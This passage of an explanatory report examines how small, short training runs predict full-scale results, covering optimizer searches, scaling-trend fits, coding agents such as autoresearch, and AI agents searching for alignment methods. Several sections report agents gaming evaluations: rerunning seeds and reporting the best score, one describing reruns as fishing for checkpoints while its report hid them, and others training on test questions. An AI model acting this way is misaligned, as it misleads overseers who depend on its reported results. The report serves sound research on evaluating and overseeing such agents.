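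The remedy is particularly suited to choosing training data. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns little, and its loss mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. The remedy can't help a team choose a learning rate, and it would be a strange way to compare optimizers. Wang and colleagues tested it only with a single pass through the data, and their large models had at most 1 billion weights.

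### Lion and the funnel

A search for new optimizers at Google involved a much larger gap in model size. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved an optimizer as a short computer program. The search started from AdamW, repeatedly copied a promising program, and randomly changed one of its statements. It scored each new program by training a small model, which took at most 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips.

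A search on 100 chips generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs in about three days. Most were duplicates of earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed a training run. The search was necessary because good programs are rare. Even the best of more than 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW on a low-compute task.

Results on the small tasks could also be misleading. Chen and colleagues ran the search 50 times and checked its progress on a task about 500 times larger. Scores on the small tasks kept improving, but scores on the larger task eventually got worse because the search was finding programs that worked only on the small tasks. This happened early in half of the searches. Searches in which it happened later tended to find optimizers that also worked on larger models.

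The researchers therefore added a funnel. They tested the promising programs from the small tasks on a task 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger. Unlike successive halving, the funnel can reject every candidate. However, it can't recover a program that did badly on the small tasks but would have done well on large ones.

The researchers simplified one of the surviving candidates by hand to produce an optimizer called Lion. Lion keeps a running average of how each weight should move but uses only the average's direction, so every weight moves by the same amount in each step, apart from weight decay. The final tests were more than 10,000 times larger than the tasks in the search.

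Lion carried over well to image models. It raised accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark by up to 2 percentage points, and on a larger image collection it matched AdamW with as little as a fifth of the compute. Two optimizers from an earlier automated search did worse than AdamW in the same kind of test. The results for language models were mixed. Lion was up to twice as fast as AdamW on a collection of books. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, with models of up to 7.5 billion weights, models trained with Lion had no different loss from those trained with Adafactor, another standard optimizer. The Lion models scored slightly higher on average on 24 language tasks, though Chen and colleagues say the loss is arguably a more reliable measure.

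Later comparisons of Lion gave conflicting results. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes a 2024 test by the inventors of another optimizer, Sophia. On a model with 355 million weights, they found that AdamW was slightly better than Lion and that Sophia was better than both. The paper suggests that inventors may simply be better at tuning their own optimizer.

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models to compare 11 optimizers. None of the three had worked on Lion, whose results depended on the batch size. On models with 124 million weights, Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens. With batches of 131,000 tokens it improved greatly and beat AdamW in the shorter runs, although AdEMAMix, which Pagliardini had co-invented, was the most consistent leader. Lion ignores the size of each adjustment,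 so it reacts as strongly to a weak signal as to a clear one, and the noise of small batches hurts it more. Chen and colleagues had already found that, on one vision model, Lion worked best with batches of 4,096 images and AdamW with 256. A search that fixes the batch size can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about Lion at any model size.

### Fitting a trend across sizes

Some candidates trail on small models but gain as the models grow. To find them, a team can train each candidate at several sizes and extend the trend. Suppose two recipes, P and Q, have these losses (the numbers are again invented):

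| Weights | Loss of P | Loss of Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.60 | 3.80 | P |
| 40 million | 3.28 | 3.37 | P |
| 160 million | 3.02 | 3.04 | P |
| 640 million (forecast) | 2.82 | 2.79 | Q |
| 2,560 million (forecast) | 2.66 | 2.60 | Q |

P leads at all three sizes tested, so a team that tests at any one of them chooses P. But its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09 to 0.02 as the models grow. If both losses are approaching a floor of 2.00, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 20 percent for P and 24 percent for Q each time the size quadruples. If those rates continue, Q will be ahead at 640 million weights.

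The forecast is fragile. If noise had raised Q's loss at 160 million weights by 0.06, the same method would have put P narrowly ahead at 2,560 million. The forecast also depends on the floor, which is a guess. A curve with a floor of 2.10 for Q fits its three measured losses to within 0.01, but P would then eventually retake the lead at enormous sizes because its floor is lower.

Lourie and colleagues encountered both problems with real models. They fitted trends to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. The results depended mainly on tuning. Trying 4 or 16 random settings per model size gave no usable trend, 64 gave a clear but imprecise one, and only 256 gave an accurate one.

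Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The formula for random search implies that a team must try 37 random settings to have a 95 percent chance of finding one this good for the smaller model, but only 10 for the larger one. The small runs take very little compute, however. If data grows in proportion to model size, a single run at 1 billion weights uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

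Even a well-tuned trend becomes unreliable far from the data. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent sets of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the forecasts agreed near those sizes but diverged further out because the estimated floors varied widely. The researchers advise against simply choosing the recipe with the lowest forecast.

They tested their approach on the choice between pre-norm and post-norm, which the field took almost three years to settle in favour of pre-norm. The experiments used models with 4, 34 and 134 million weights and took about as much compute as a handful of runs at 1 billion. Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested. It also stayed ahead in the forecast if both designs were assumed to have the same floor, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each had its own. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it led where the trends were most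 reliable and because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. That is reasonable, but they already knew the accepted answer.

*DataDecide* gives less reason to fit trends across model sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting them, and none chose corpora better than ranking the corpora at one size with the same compute. The corpora's trends often seemed to cross, which a ranking at one size can't predict, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. They trained each size with only one rule-of-thumb setting, so poor tuning may have hidden the trends.

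Lourie and colleagues recommend their method only for changes to the model, not for choices of data. Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data, so a team can compare their losses, but this no longer holds when the data differ.

The best-known successes of trend fitting are forecasts for a single recipe. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. They also cite many cases where predictions failed when the recipe changed, for example because a trend held only for one mixture of data. Predicting how one recipe will improve is easier than predicting which of two similar recipes will perform better, because a small error in either forecast can reverse their predicted order.

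### Training agents to extrapolate

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to choose settings for training runs that need a lot of compute, using results from runs that need little. The agents were small language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. They worked on four kinds of task: designing a model's architecture, choosing the learning rate and batch size for pretraining, choosing settings for reinforcement learning, and choosing a data mixture for fine-tuning.

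In each task, the agent receives the best settings from runs that used less compute, along with details of those runs, such as model size and amount of data. The agent reasons in writing, proposes a setting, gets the result and tries again, up to five times. The results come from a tabular benchmark, so the agent gets each one within a second.

The agent first learned to imitate successful attempts, and then practised by reinforcement learning, which gave higher rewards to proposals closer to the best setting. Regret ranges from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst. On the compute-heavy tasks, the 4-billion-weight model's average regret fell from 0.247 before training to 0.035 after both stages. It was 0.144 after imitation alone and 0.190 after reinforcement learning alone.

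In one example, the best learning rate in the small-scale runs was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million weights and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. The agent then had to choose a rate for a model with 537 million weights and ten times as much text. The untrained agent reasoned that more text needed a higher rate, ignored the effect of model size, and chose 0.0055. The trained agent considered both and chose 0.00195. Its result was only 0.67 percent better, so a large difference in regret can correspond to a small difference in loss.

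Copying the best settings from the small-scale runs did worse than the trained agent in both tasks where this was possible, because the best settings had changed. The researchers also tested an extreme case by training the agent only on experiments whose best settings were the worst ones in the final test. The agent's performance dropped but recovered quickly when they added experiments that were less misleading. An older method that doesn't reason in text had a regret of about 0.43 in the extreme case.

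The tables make the problem easier than a real search. The reinforcement learning task has only 18 combinations of settings, so five different random guesses would include the best one 28 percent of the time. Some results in the architecture task may be estimates from a statistical model instead of real training runs. Guo and colleagues extrapolated from a smaller number of tasks to estimate that the method would use 3.6 times less GPU time than existing ones over 30 tasks.

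The high-compute runs also used models not much larger than those in the low-compute runs. In pretraining, the largest test model was the same size as the largest training model, and its runs used more compute only because they used more text. The reinforcement learning experiments used a model with 3 billion weights throughout. Only the architecture and data-mixture tasks moved to larger models, and the data-mixture task went only from 3 to 7 billion weights.

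## AI agents that choose among training methods

Guo and colleagues gave their agents a table of possible settings and a fixed score. An agent that edits training code can propose anything from a new learning rate to a new kind of layer, so nobody can list the candidates in advance. It often designs the short run too, deciding how much data to use and when to stop. Its interpretation of the result then influences what it proposes next.

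Reliability is harder to measure when an agent writes its own candidates. Calculating regret or rank agreement requires the full-run value of every candidate, but an agent writes most of its candidates in response to earlier results, and different results would have led to different candidates. Researchers have therefore used other checks, such as testing all of an agent's accepted changes together in a full run, comparing its conclusions with its logs, or giving it a problem that people have already solved.

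### Karpathy's *autoresearch*

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released *autoresearch* in March 2026. In the public version, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and runs it for five minutes. It keeps the edit if validation loss, the only score, improves, and reverts it otherwise. Fortune (2026) describes a two-day search in which the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

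That search used a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model in nanochat, his open-source code for training small language models. The changes cut nanochat's record time for training a model that outscores GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 11 percent. The models are compared on CORE, a combination of 22 tests.

In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy writes that every improvement in the new record came from a private version of *autoresearch*, and that the changes "easily translated" to the larger model. He doesn't give the length of the private version's test runs, but 700 experiments in two days would average about four minutes each if they ran one at a time.

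The record was a good test of the 20 changes as a group, because the model had twice as many layers and the agent had not optimized CORE. The improvement is also unlikely to be luck. Karpathy had trained the previous record's recipe seven times, with CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268 and an average of 0.2571. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. The new recipe averaged 0.2690 over five runs, even though he had cut the training text from 9.5 to 8.7 tokens per weight. If the new recipe's scores vary as much as the old one's, the difference between the averages is almost four times its standard error.

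Karpathy could have shortened the training further if he had cared only about CORE. He didn't because he also wanted the validation loss to stay below the previous record's, and it was only slightly lower (0.71808 compared with 0.71854).

A second round of *autoresearch* reduced the record from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Karpathy explains in a Hacker News comment that he had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent proposed more tuning, but also new architecture components, some of which helped. A tuner that only searches within ranges set by a person could not have found the new components.

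### One result for twenty changes

A single test of 20 changes measures only their combined effect. The 11 percent could come from 20 changes that save about half a percent each, or just as well from four that save 4 percent each and sixteen that each add back 0.3 percent. The effect of each change may also depend on which others are present.

Each of the 20 changes had passed its own test on the 12-layer model, but some may have passed by luck. Under the earlier calculation for a loop that stores its best score, 700 useless changes would produce about six false acceptances. Other searches kept a larger share of their changes. Garry's List describes one by Karpathy, run on eight H100 GPUs, that had kept 29 of 276.

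To find out what each change contributes at full size, Karpathy would have to remove them one at a time and retrain the 24-layer model. Doing this once for each change would take 36 hours on the eight GPUs, and one run each would not be enough. If the gain in CORE were spread evenly, each change would contribute about 0.0006, a ninth of the standard deviation between runs of the old recipe. Validation loss is much less noisy, so comparing it would need fewer repeats.

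The combined test also doesn't show whether any of the roughly 680 changes that the agent rejected would have helped the larger model. An earlier nanochat record shows how some of them might have. Karpathy had tuned the batch size to 0.5 million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. Doubling the batch size was the main change in a recipe that reduced the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours, and a search on the 12-layer model would probably have rejected it. Karpathy then added a formula that sets the batch size according to the model's depth.

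Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) illustrates that removing changes one at a time can be worthwhile. The company let two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, work for about two weeks on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun where the goal is to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer and related settings but not the model or the data. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code's best recipe reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human recipe.

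About 20 of those 60 steps came from a final round in which the agent removed components and retuned some of the remaining settings. Several components it had accepted earlier were making the recipe worse. Prime Intellect observed that both agents tended to keep adding components and rarely tried to remove any. Removal rounds accounted for only about 5 percent of all runs.

### How agents shorten their own tests

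An agent can write candidate training methods much faster than it can train models with them, so it must choose which ones to run in full. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to choose. In one, a language model reads each candidate's plan and code, along with the results of earlier candidates, and predicts which will do better. In the other, an agent runs small pilot experiments before choosing.

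The researchers tested both methods on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier searches, which covered 40 machine learning tasks. GPT-5 made the choices:

| Basis for the choice | Pairs chosen correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Reading plans, code and earlier results | 64.7% |
| Pilot experiments, 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| Pilot experiments, 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| Pilot experiments, 4 hours | 84.0% |

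Five minutes of experiments helped far more than careful reading, but further time added little. Increasing the time from five minutes to four hours raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would separate close contenders, because the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal scores. They also counted a candidate as better if it or any of its later modifications reached the higher test score. The original searches concentrated on candidates with strong early scores, which gave those candidates more chances to reach a high score. This could make early results seem more predictive than they are, a bias that Foster and colleagues acknowledge.

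To fit a pilot into 5 or 30 minutes, the agents simplified the candidates. They usually scored each one on a single split of the data, instead of training it several times on different splits. They often trained on a sample of the data, used fewer epochs and smaller batches, and replaced ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are averaged) with a single model. The prompt had suggested some of these simplifications.

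Most of the changes to the training itself went with better choices, perhaps because they allowed the pilot to finish. Scoring on several splits did not consistently help, since those pilots often ran out of time. Three shortcuts went with worse choices:

- Training on a sample instead of the full data made the estimates less reliable.
- Removing the learning-rate schedule caused a severe drop in accuracy.
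- Removing or simplifying data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, also caused a severe drop.

Foster and colleagues explain the last two by noting that candidates for these tasks often need those techniques to do well. A pilot run without them tests a different recipe. This increases the stand-in error *m* in the formula for short-run scores, and does so more for some candidates than for others, so it can change their order.

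The evidence about individual shortcuts is only correlational. The researchers found the shortcuts by searching the agents' code for keywords, and the agents decided when to use each one. A shortcut could therefore look harmful because agents used it mostly on difficult tasks.

The agents also used their limited time poorly. They tended to stop early, and when prompted to continue, they mostly adjusted the settings of experiments they had already run. Foster and colleagues got more informative pilots by telling the agent it had 45 minutes when it really had five, and by having a separate model suggest the next experiment.

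### What better choices are worth

Choosing correctly between two candidates is easier than finding the best of many. In the full system, the agent writes 15 modified versions of its best program at each step, and a knockout tournament decides which one to run. The best version has to win up to four comparisons. If it has a 78.5 percent chance in each, it wins all four about 38 percent of the time, compared with a 7 percent chance of being picked at random. At the accuracy of four-hour pilots, it would win all four about 50 percent of the time.

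Foster and colleagues measured the overall benefit on 20 other tasks, with 24 hours of GPU time for each search and ten searches per task. They used a smaller language model, Qwen3.6-27B, both to write the candidates and to choose among them. A score of 1 matches the best published result on a task:

| How the search picks one of the 15 versions | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Reading plans, code and earlier results | 0.711 |
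| Five-minute pilots | 0.729 |
| Full runs of all 15, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

Pilots captured about 70 percent of the possible gain from picking the version with the best validation score, and reading alone captured about 40 percent. Searches with pilots started slowly because the pilots took up part of the 24 hours, but they took 15.5 hours to reach the score that random picking reached in 24 hours. Searches that relied on reading reached it in 14.9 hours.

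The advantage was modest compared with the variation between searches. On a randomly chosen task, a search using either method had about a 59 percent chance of beating a search that picked at random, and the 95 percent intervals began just above 50 percent.

### When false improvements steer the search

An agent that accepts a useless change because of a lucky score may draw a general lesson from it. Suppose an agent gets a lucky score after lengthening the learning-rate warm-up and concludes that warm-up matters. It then tries six more warm-up lengths, none of which makes a difference. On average, the best of the six will score about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise above its true performance, and the agent may take this as confirmation.

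*Open-Endedness Bench* (October 2026) measured how often agents build on such mistakes. Its researchers used a language model to extract each agent's conclusions from its logs, then compared those conclusions with the recorded results. For the nanoGPT speedrun, they had 310 experiments with a recorded result:

| How the agent read the result | Truly beat the best so far | Later experiment built on it |
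|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 91% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No conclusion stated | 3% | 33% |

Results that the agents read as improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than results they dismissed. But 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments built on a false improvement. The researchers attribute the errors to noise, because repeating an identical run changed the loss by more than most changes to the training recipe did.

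The 16 percent figure relies on a strict definition of improvement, in which a change must beat the best result of the whole search. An agent could reasonably call a change progress if it only improved on the version it modified. However, the check uses recorded scores, so it would count a run that beat the best score by luck as a true improvement.

When agents designed computer hardware, their conclusions were no better than chance. Results they read as improvements beat the best so far 29 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they stated no conclusion. Fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36 percent of these experiments but produced only 10 percent of the real gain. In nine of ten tasks across the whole study, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. This doesn't prove that new ideas caused the better results, but the pattern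 remained when the researchers adjusted for run length.

METR, an organization that tests AI agents, also had to separate real speedrun gains from noise. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and operating costs to improve a recipe that people had already refined many times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but closer checks showed their gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

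### Picking the best of several runs

Seed noise can mislead a careful agent. An agent can also exploit the noise by repeating a run until it gets a good score.

*Open-Endedness Bench* found this behaviour in logs from PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. Agents based on GPT models rarely broke the rules. In three of the four cases where they did, they reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best result. In 22 of the 24 violations by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the agent instead used test questions to write training examples, often after checking which questions the model had got wrong. Running more seeds would not reveal this problem, because the recipe scores higher on that test every time.

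The research group Epoch AI saw agents exploit noise on a harder task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can match a recent human discovery without having seen it. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two agents, based on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received a strong existing training method as a baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours to invent one that scored higher, without internet access.

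Neither method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods the agent had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

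Both agents nevertheless overstated how well their methods performed. When they struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. The logs show that both agents had recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye excluded these gains but are unsure how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

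A program that relied on the reported scores would have accepted Fable 5's useless method. Statistical corrections would not have helped much, because they depend on knowing how many runs the agent made, and people had to read the logs to find that out. The 35 and 15 percent figures come from one task and one human method, so they are weak evidence about how agents would do on other problems.

### Good ideas dropped after poor tests

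In a few cases, an agent dropped an idea that other people had already shown to work, so its decision is more clearly a false rejection.

An agent always tests its own implementation of a method, so one bug can make a good method look bad. Epoch AI repeated its test with newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. The method was sound, so the fault must have been in the agent's implementation or its tests. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO's score when Owen and Bye gave it the full text of the paper.

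Prime Intellect's agents made a similar mistake with the optimizer Soap. They often tested a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and the team suspects that the agents dropped several promising methods for this reason, including Soap in the first round. In the last round, both agents' best recipes used a form of Soap for part of the network. Wen and colleagues had found that doubling Soap's learning rate could erase its advantage over another optimizer, so testing Soap without tuning it is not very informative. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, which puts candidates that improve late at a disadvantage.

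In another round, the team required every idea to be new. The agents proposed many, but none beat the baseline. Tests of this kind make it hard to know how many of those ideas were actually bad.

The most detailed evidence on rejected ideas comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Princeton. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers but not the papers' methods or findings, a setup they call a shadow evaluation. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional credits for GPU time. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

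Both agents proposed directions that closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and dropped the hypotheses when the results were negative. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, or about 7 percent of the available time, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The resulting papers were both clearly rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

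This suggests false rejection but does not prove it. The original researchers had spent months on similar ideas and produced a paper from them, so the ideas probably deserved a better test. However, the agents' versions may have differed in ways that mattered. The questions were also broader than a choice between training recipes, and no single score could answer them.

A shortage of resources doesn't explain the poor tests, since both agents spent less than half of the $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The hardware-design agents in *Open-Endedness Bench* also stopped early. Half of them used at most 19 percent of their time, and on every task the best run stopped later than the worst.

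AI reviewers also warned the agents that their evidence was weak. The agents had sent them drafts, as instructed, and the reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings and continued in the same direction, although the obvious response would have been to get better data and run a new test.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI agent had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on AI improving itself, and that this could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about the cause of the failures. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought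 they had committed to their early conclusions and could no longer make good use of criticism. To check whether the software around the model caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same ones.

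## When the candidates are alignment methods

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving users or helping with dangerous requests. AI agents now search for alignment methods much as they search for faster training recipes, by running short tests and keeping what scores best. Noise and model size cause the same errors here, but a more basic problem is that developers can only estimate an alignment method's full-run value with more tests, even after a full training run. That value is how the model behaves in deployment, across millions of conversations and tasks that nobody has seen yet. A team that wants a low loss, by contrast, can train the winner in full and measure its loss on new text.

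### What an alignment score can miss

In the formula for short-run scores, the difference between test results and deployed behaviour is part of the stand-in error, *m*. Longer training or more seeds will not shrink that difference.

Rare failures barely affect a test score. Suppose a model trained with one method gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, and a model trained with another does so in one out of 10,000. Over a million conversations, the first gives about 1,000 harmful answers and the second about 100. But on a test of 200 prompts, there is an 80 percent chance that neither model gives a harmful answer and both methods get a perfect score. Benchmark designers deal with this by writing prompts that provoke the failure often enough to measure. The score then depends on how closely those prompts resemble the situations in which the model would fail in real use.

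Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. Testing 150 methods once each on a two-day task would take 300 days of running time, compared with about three days for 150 half-hour tests.

A method can also raise a safety score by damaging something the test doesn't cover. For example, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests.

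### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. They hope the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to do this. Anthropic calls such agents *automated alignment researchers* (AARs). The teacher had half a billion weights and the student 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student judged which of two chat responses people preferred.

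The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on test data, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60 percent accuracy, a student at 75 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher. Dividing by the gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies noise. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy gained by chance adds 0.05 to the PGR.

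Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The comparison is uneven, because the agents could invent new methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents' starting directions also mattered, because a selector can only choose among the methods proposed. Each agent had received a different, deliberately vague research direction. In a separate run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

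Selection bias probably raised the 0.97 somewhat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test data in effect became validation data, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the winning method also worked on data not used to choose it.

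### New tasks and a production model

The researchers took two methods from the chat task and applied them to judging maths and programming answers. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic gives these results:

| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the chat task (0.97) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The second method left the student worse than its teacher at programming. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, and these were much weaker for programming than for maths. A search on the chat task alone would not have revealed this problem.

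On maths and programming, some high-scoring methods exploited patterns peculiar to the datasets. These methods still did well on the researchers' out-of-distribution tests, which used harder or different questions in the same field. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. The best of several configurations improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise and may be slightly too high because it was the best result.

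Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, its PGR was 0.78, while the best method reached 0.97. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's preference between the two responses, and trains the student on the corrected labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-letter choice between A and B. They did not try letting the model reason before it answered.

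That explanation is plausible but untested. The trial doesn't show that the 0.97 method would fail on a production model, since nobody reports trying it there, but it leaves the study with no example of a method that worked at that scale. The researchers think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. Testing on small models could also reject methods that would work on larger ones. Methods based on reinforcement learning, for example, mostly failed on the small models but might have worked on larger ones.

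### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, moved from one research problem to ten kinds of misbehaviour. The latest version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and concludes that the agents' methods "largely" preserve a model's general abilities. An earlier version omitted the word "largely". The main results are the same.

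For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a model with 2 to 7 billion weights. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method on one GPU, and shared their results. Each search ended after 48 hours or when progress stopped. The agents could not train the model on answers from a stronger model, so the improvement had to come from the method. They proposed 1,601 methods across all the searches.

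Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score for one benchmark was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report these combined scores for the winning methods, which they also tried on larger models:

| Failure | Example of the behaviour | Gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
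| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
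| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The combined score is a geometric mean, so it is hard to win by improving only some of the benchmarks. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks, its score is 40 percent, compared with an arithmetic mean of 57 percent. If performance on any benchmark does not improve, the score is zero.

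Under this rule, a little luck can change a method's score a lot when the method closes almost none of the gap on one benchmark. A method that closes 80, 80 and 0 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 0. If it closes 2 percent of the last gap instead, it scores 23. On a 200-question test where the untrained model is right half the time, that 2 percent is two extra correct answers.

The half-hour limit also affected which methods entered the search. Few agents proposed reinforcement learning, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this to having only one GPU and 30 minutes. The scores can't show whether such methods would have won with more training.

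### Tests outside the search

Each failure had one held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. This is good evidence that the searches found real improvements rather than lucky scores. However, the researchers chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the search benchmarks. For deception, they tested whether the model lies under pressure in new scenarios, but not whether it lies when instructed to. For power seeking, they used other games from a benchmark that the search also used.

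The next test was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The researchers audited whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out score, so the audit, unlike the held-out benchmark, had no influence on the choice. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

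The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Some of these were from different model families, which makes the test harder. But the largest had only 14 billion weights, and the test compared each method only with models that had no alignment training from the search. It therefore shows that the methods still helped, but not whether they would still rank first among the candidates.

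The researchers also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The participants contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each, but could not revise an idea after seeing its results. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities.

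Anthropic reports that, for deception, the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while the agents' winning methods closed 85 percent on average over several searches. These figures compare typical human ideas with the best results of long searches. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat their study as a direct contest between people and agents. They suggest having agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

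### The best of about 150 scores

Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the agents' score for each failure is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. If 150 equally good methods each raised accuracy from 50 to 75 percent on four benchmarks with 200 questions, the choice of questions alone would give each method's combined score a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With independent errors, the best would score about 8 points too high on average. The real methods differed widely, which reduces the bias, but seed noise adds to it. A bias of this size could not produce an 82 percent score, but it could easily change which of several good methods ranks first.

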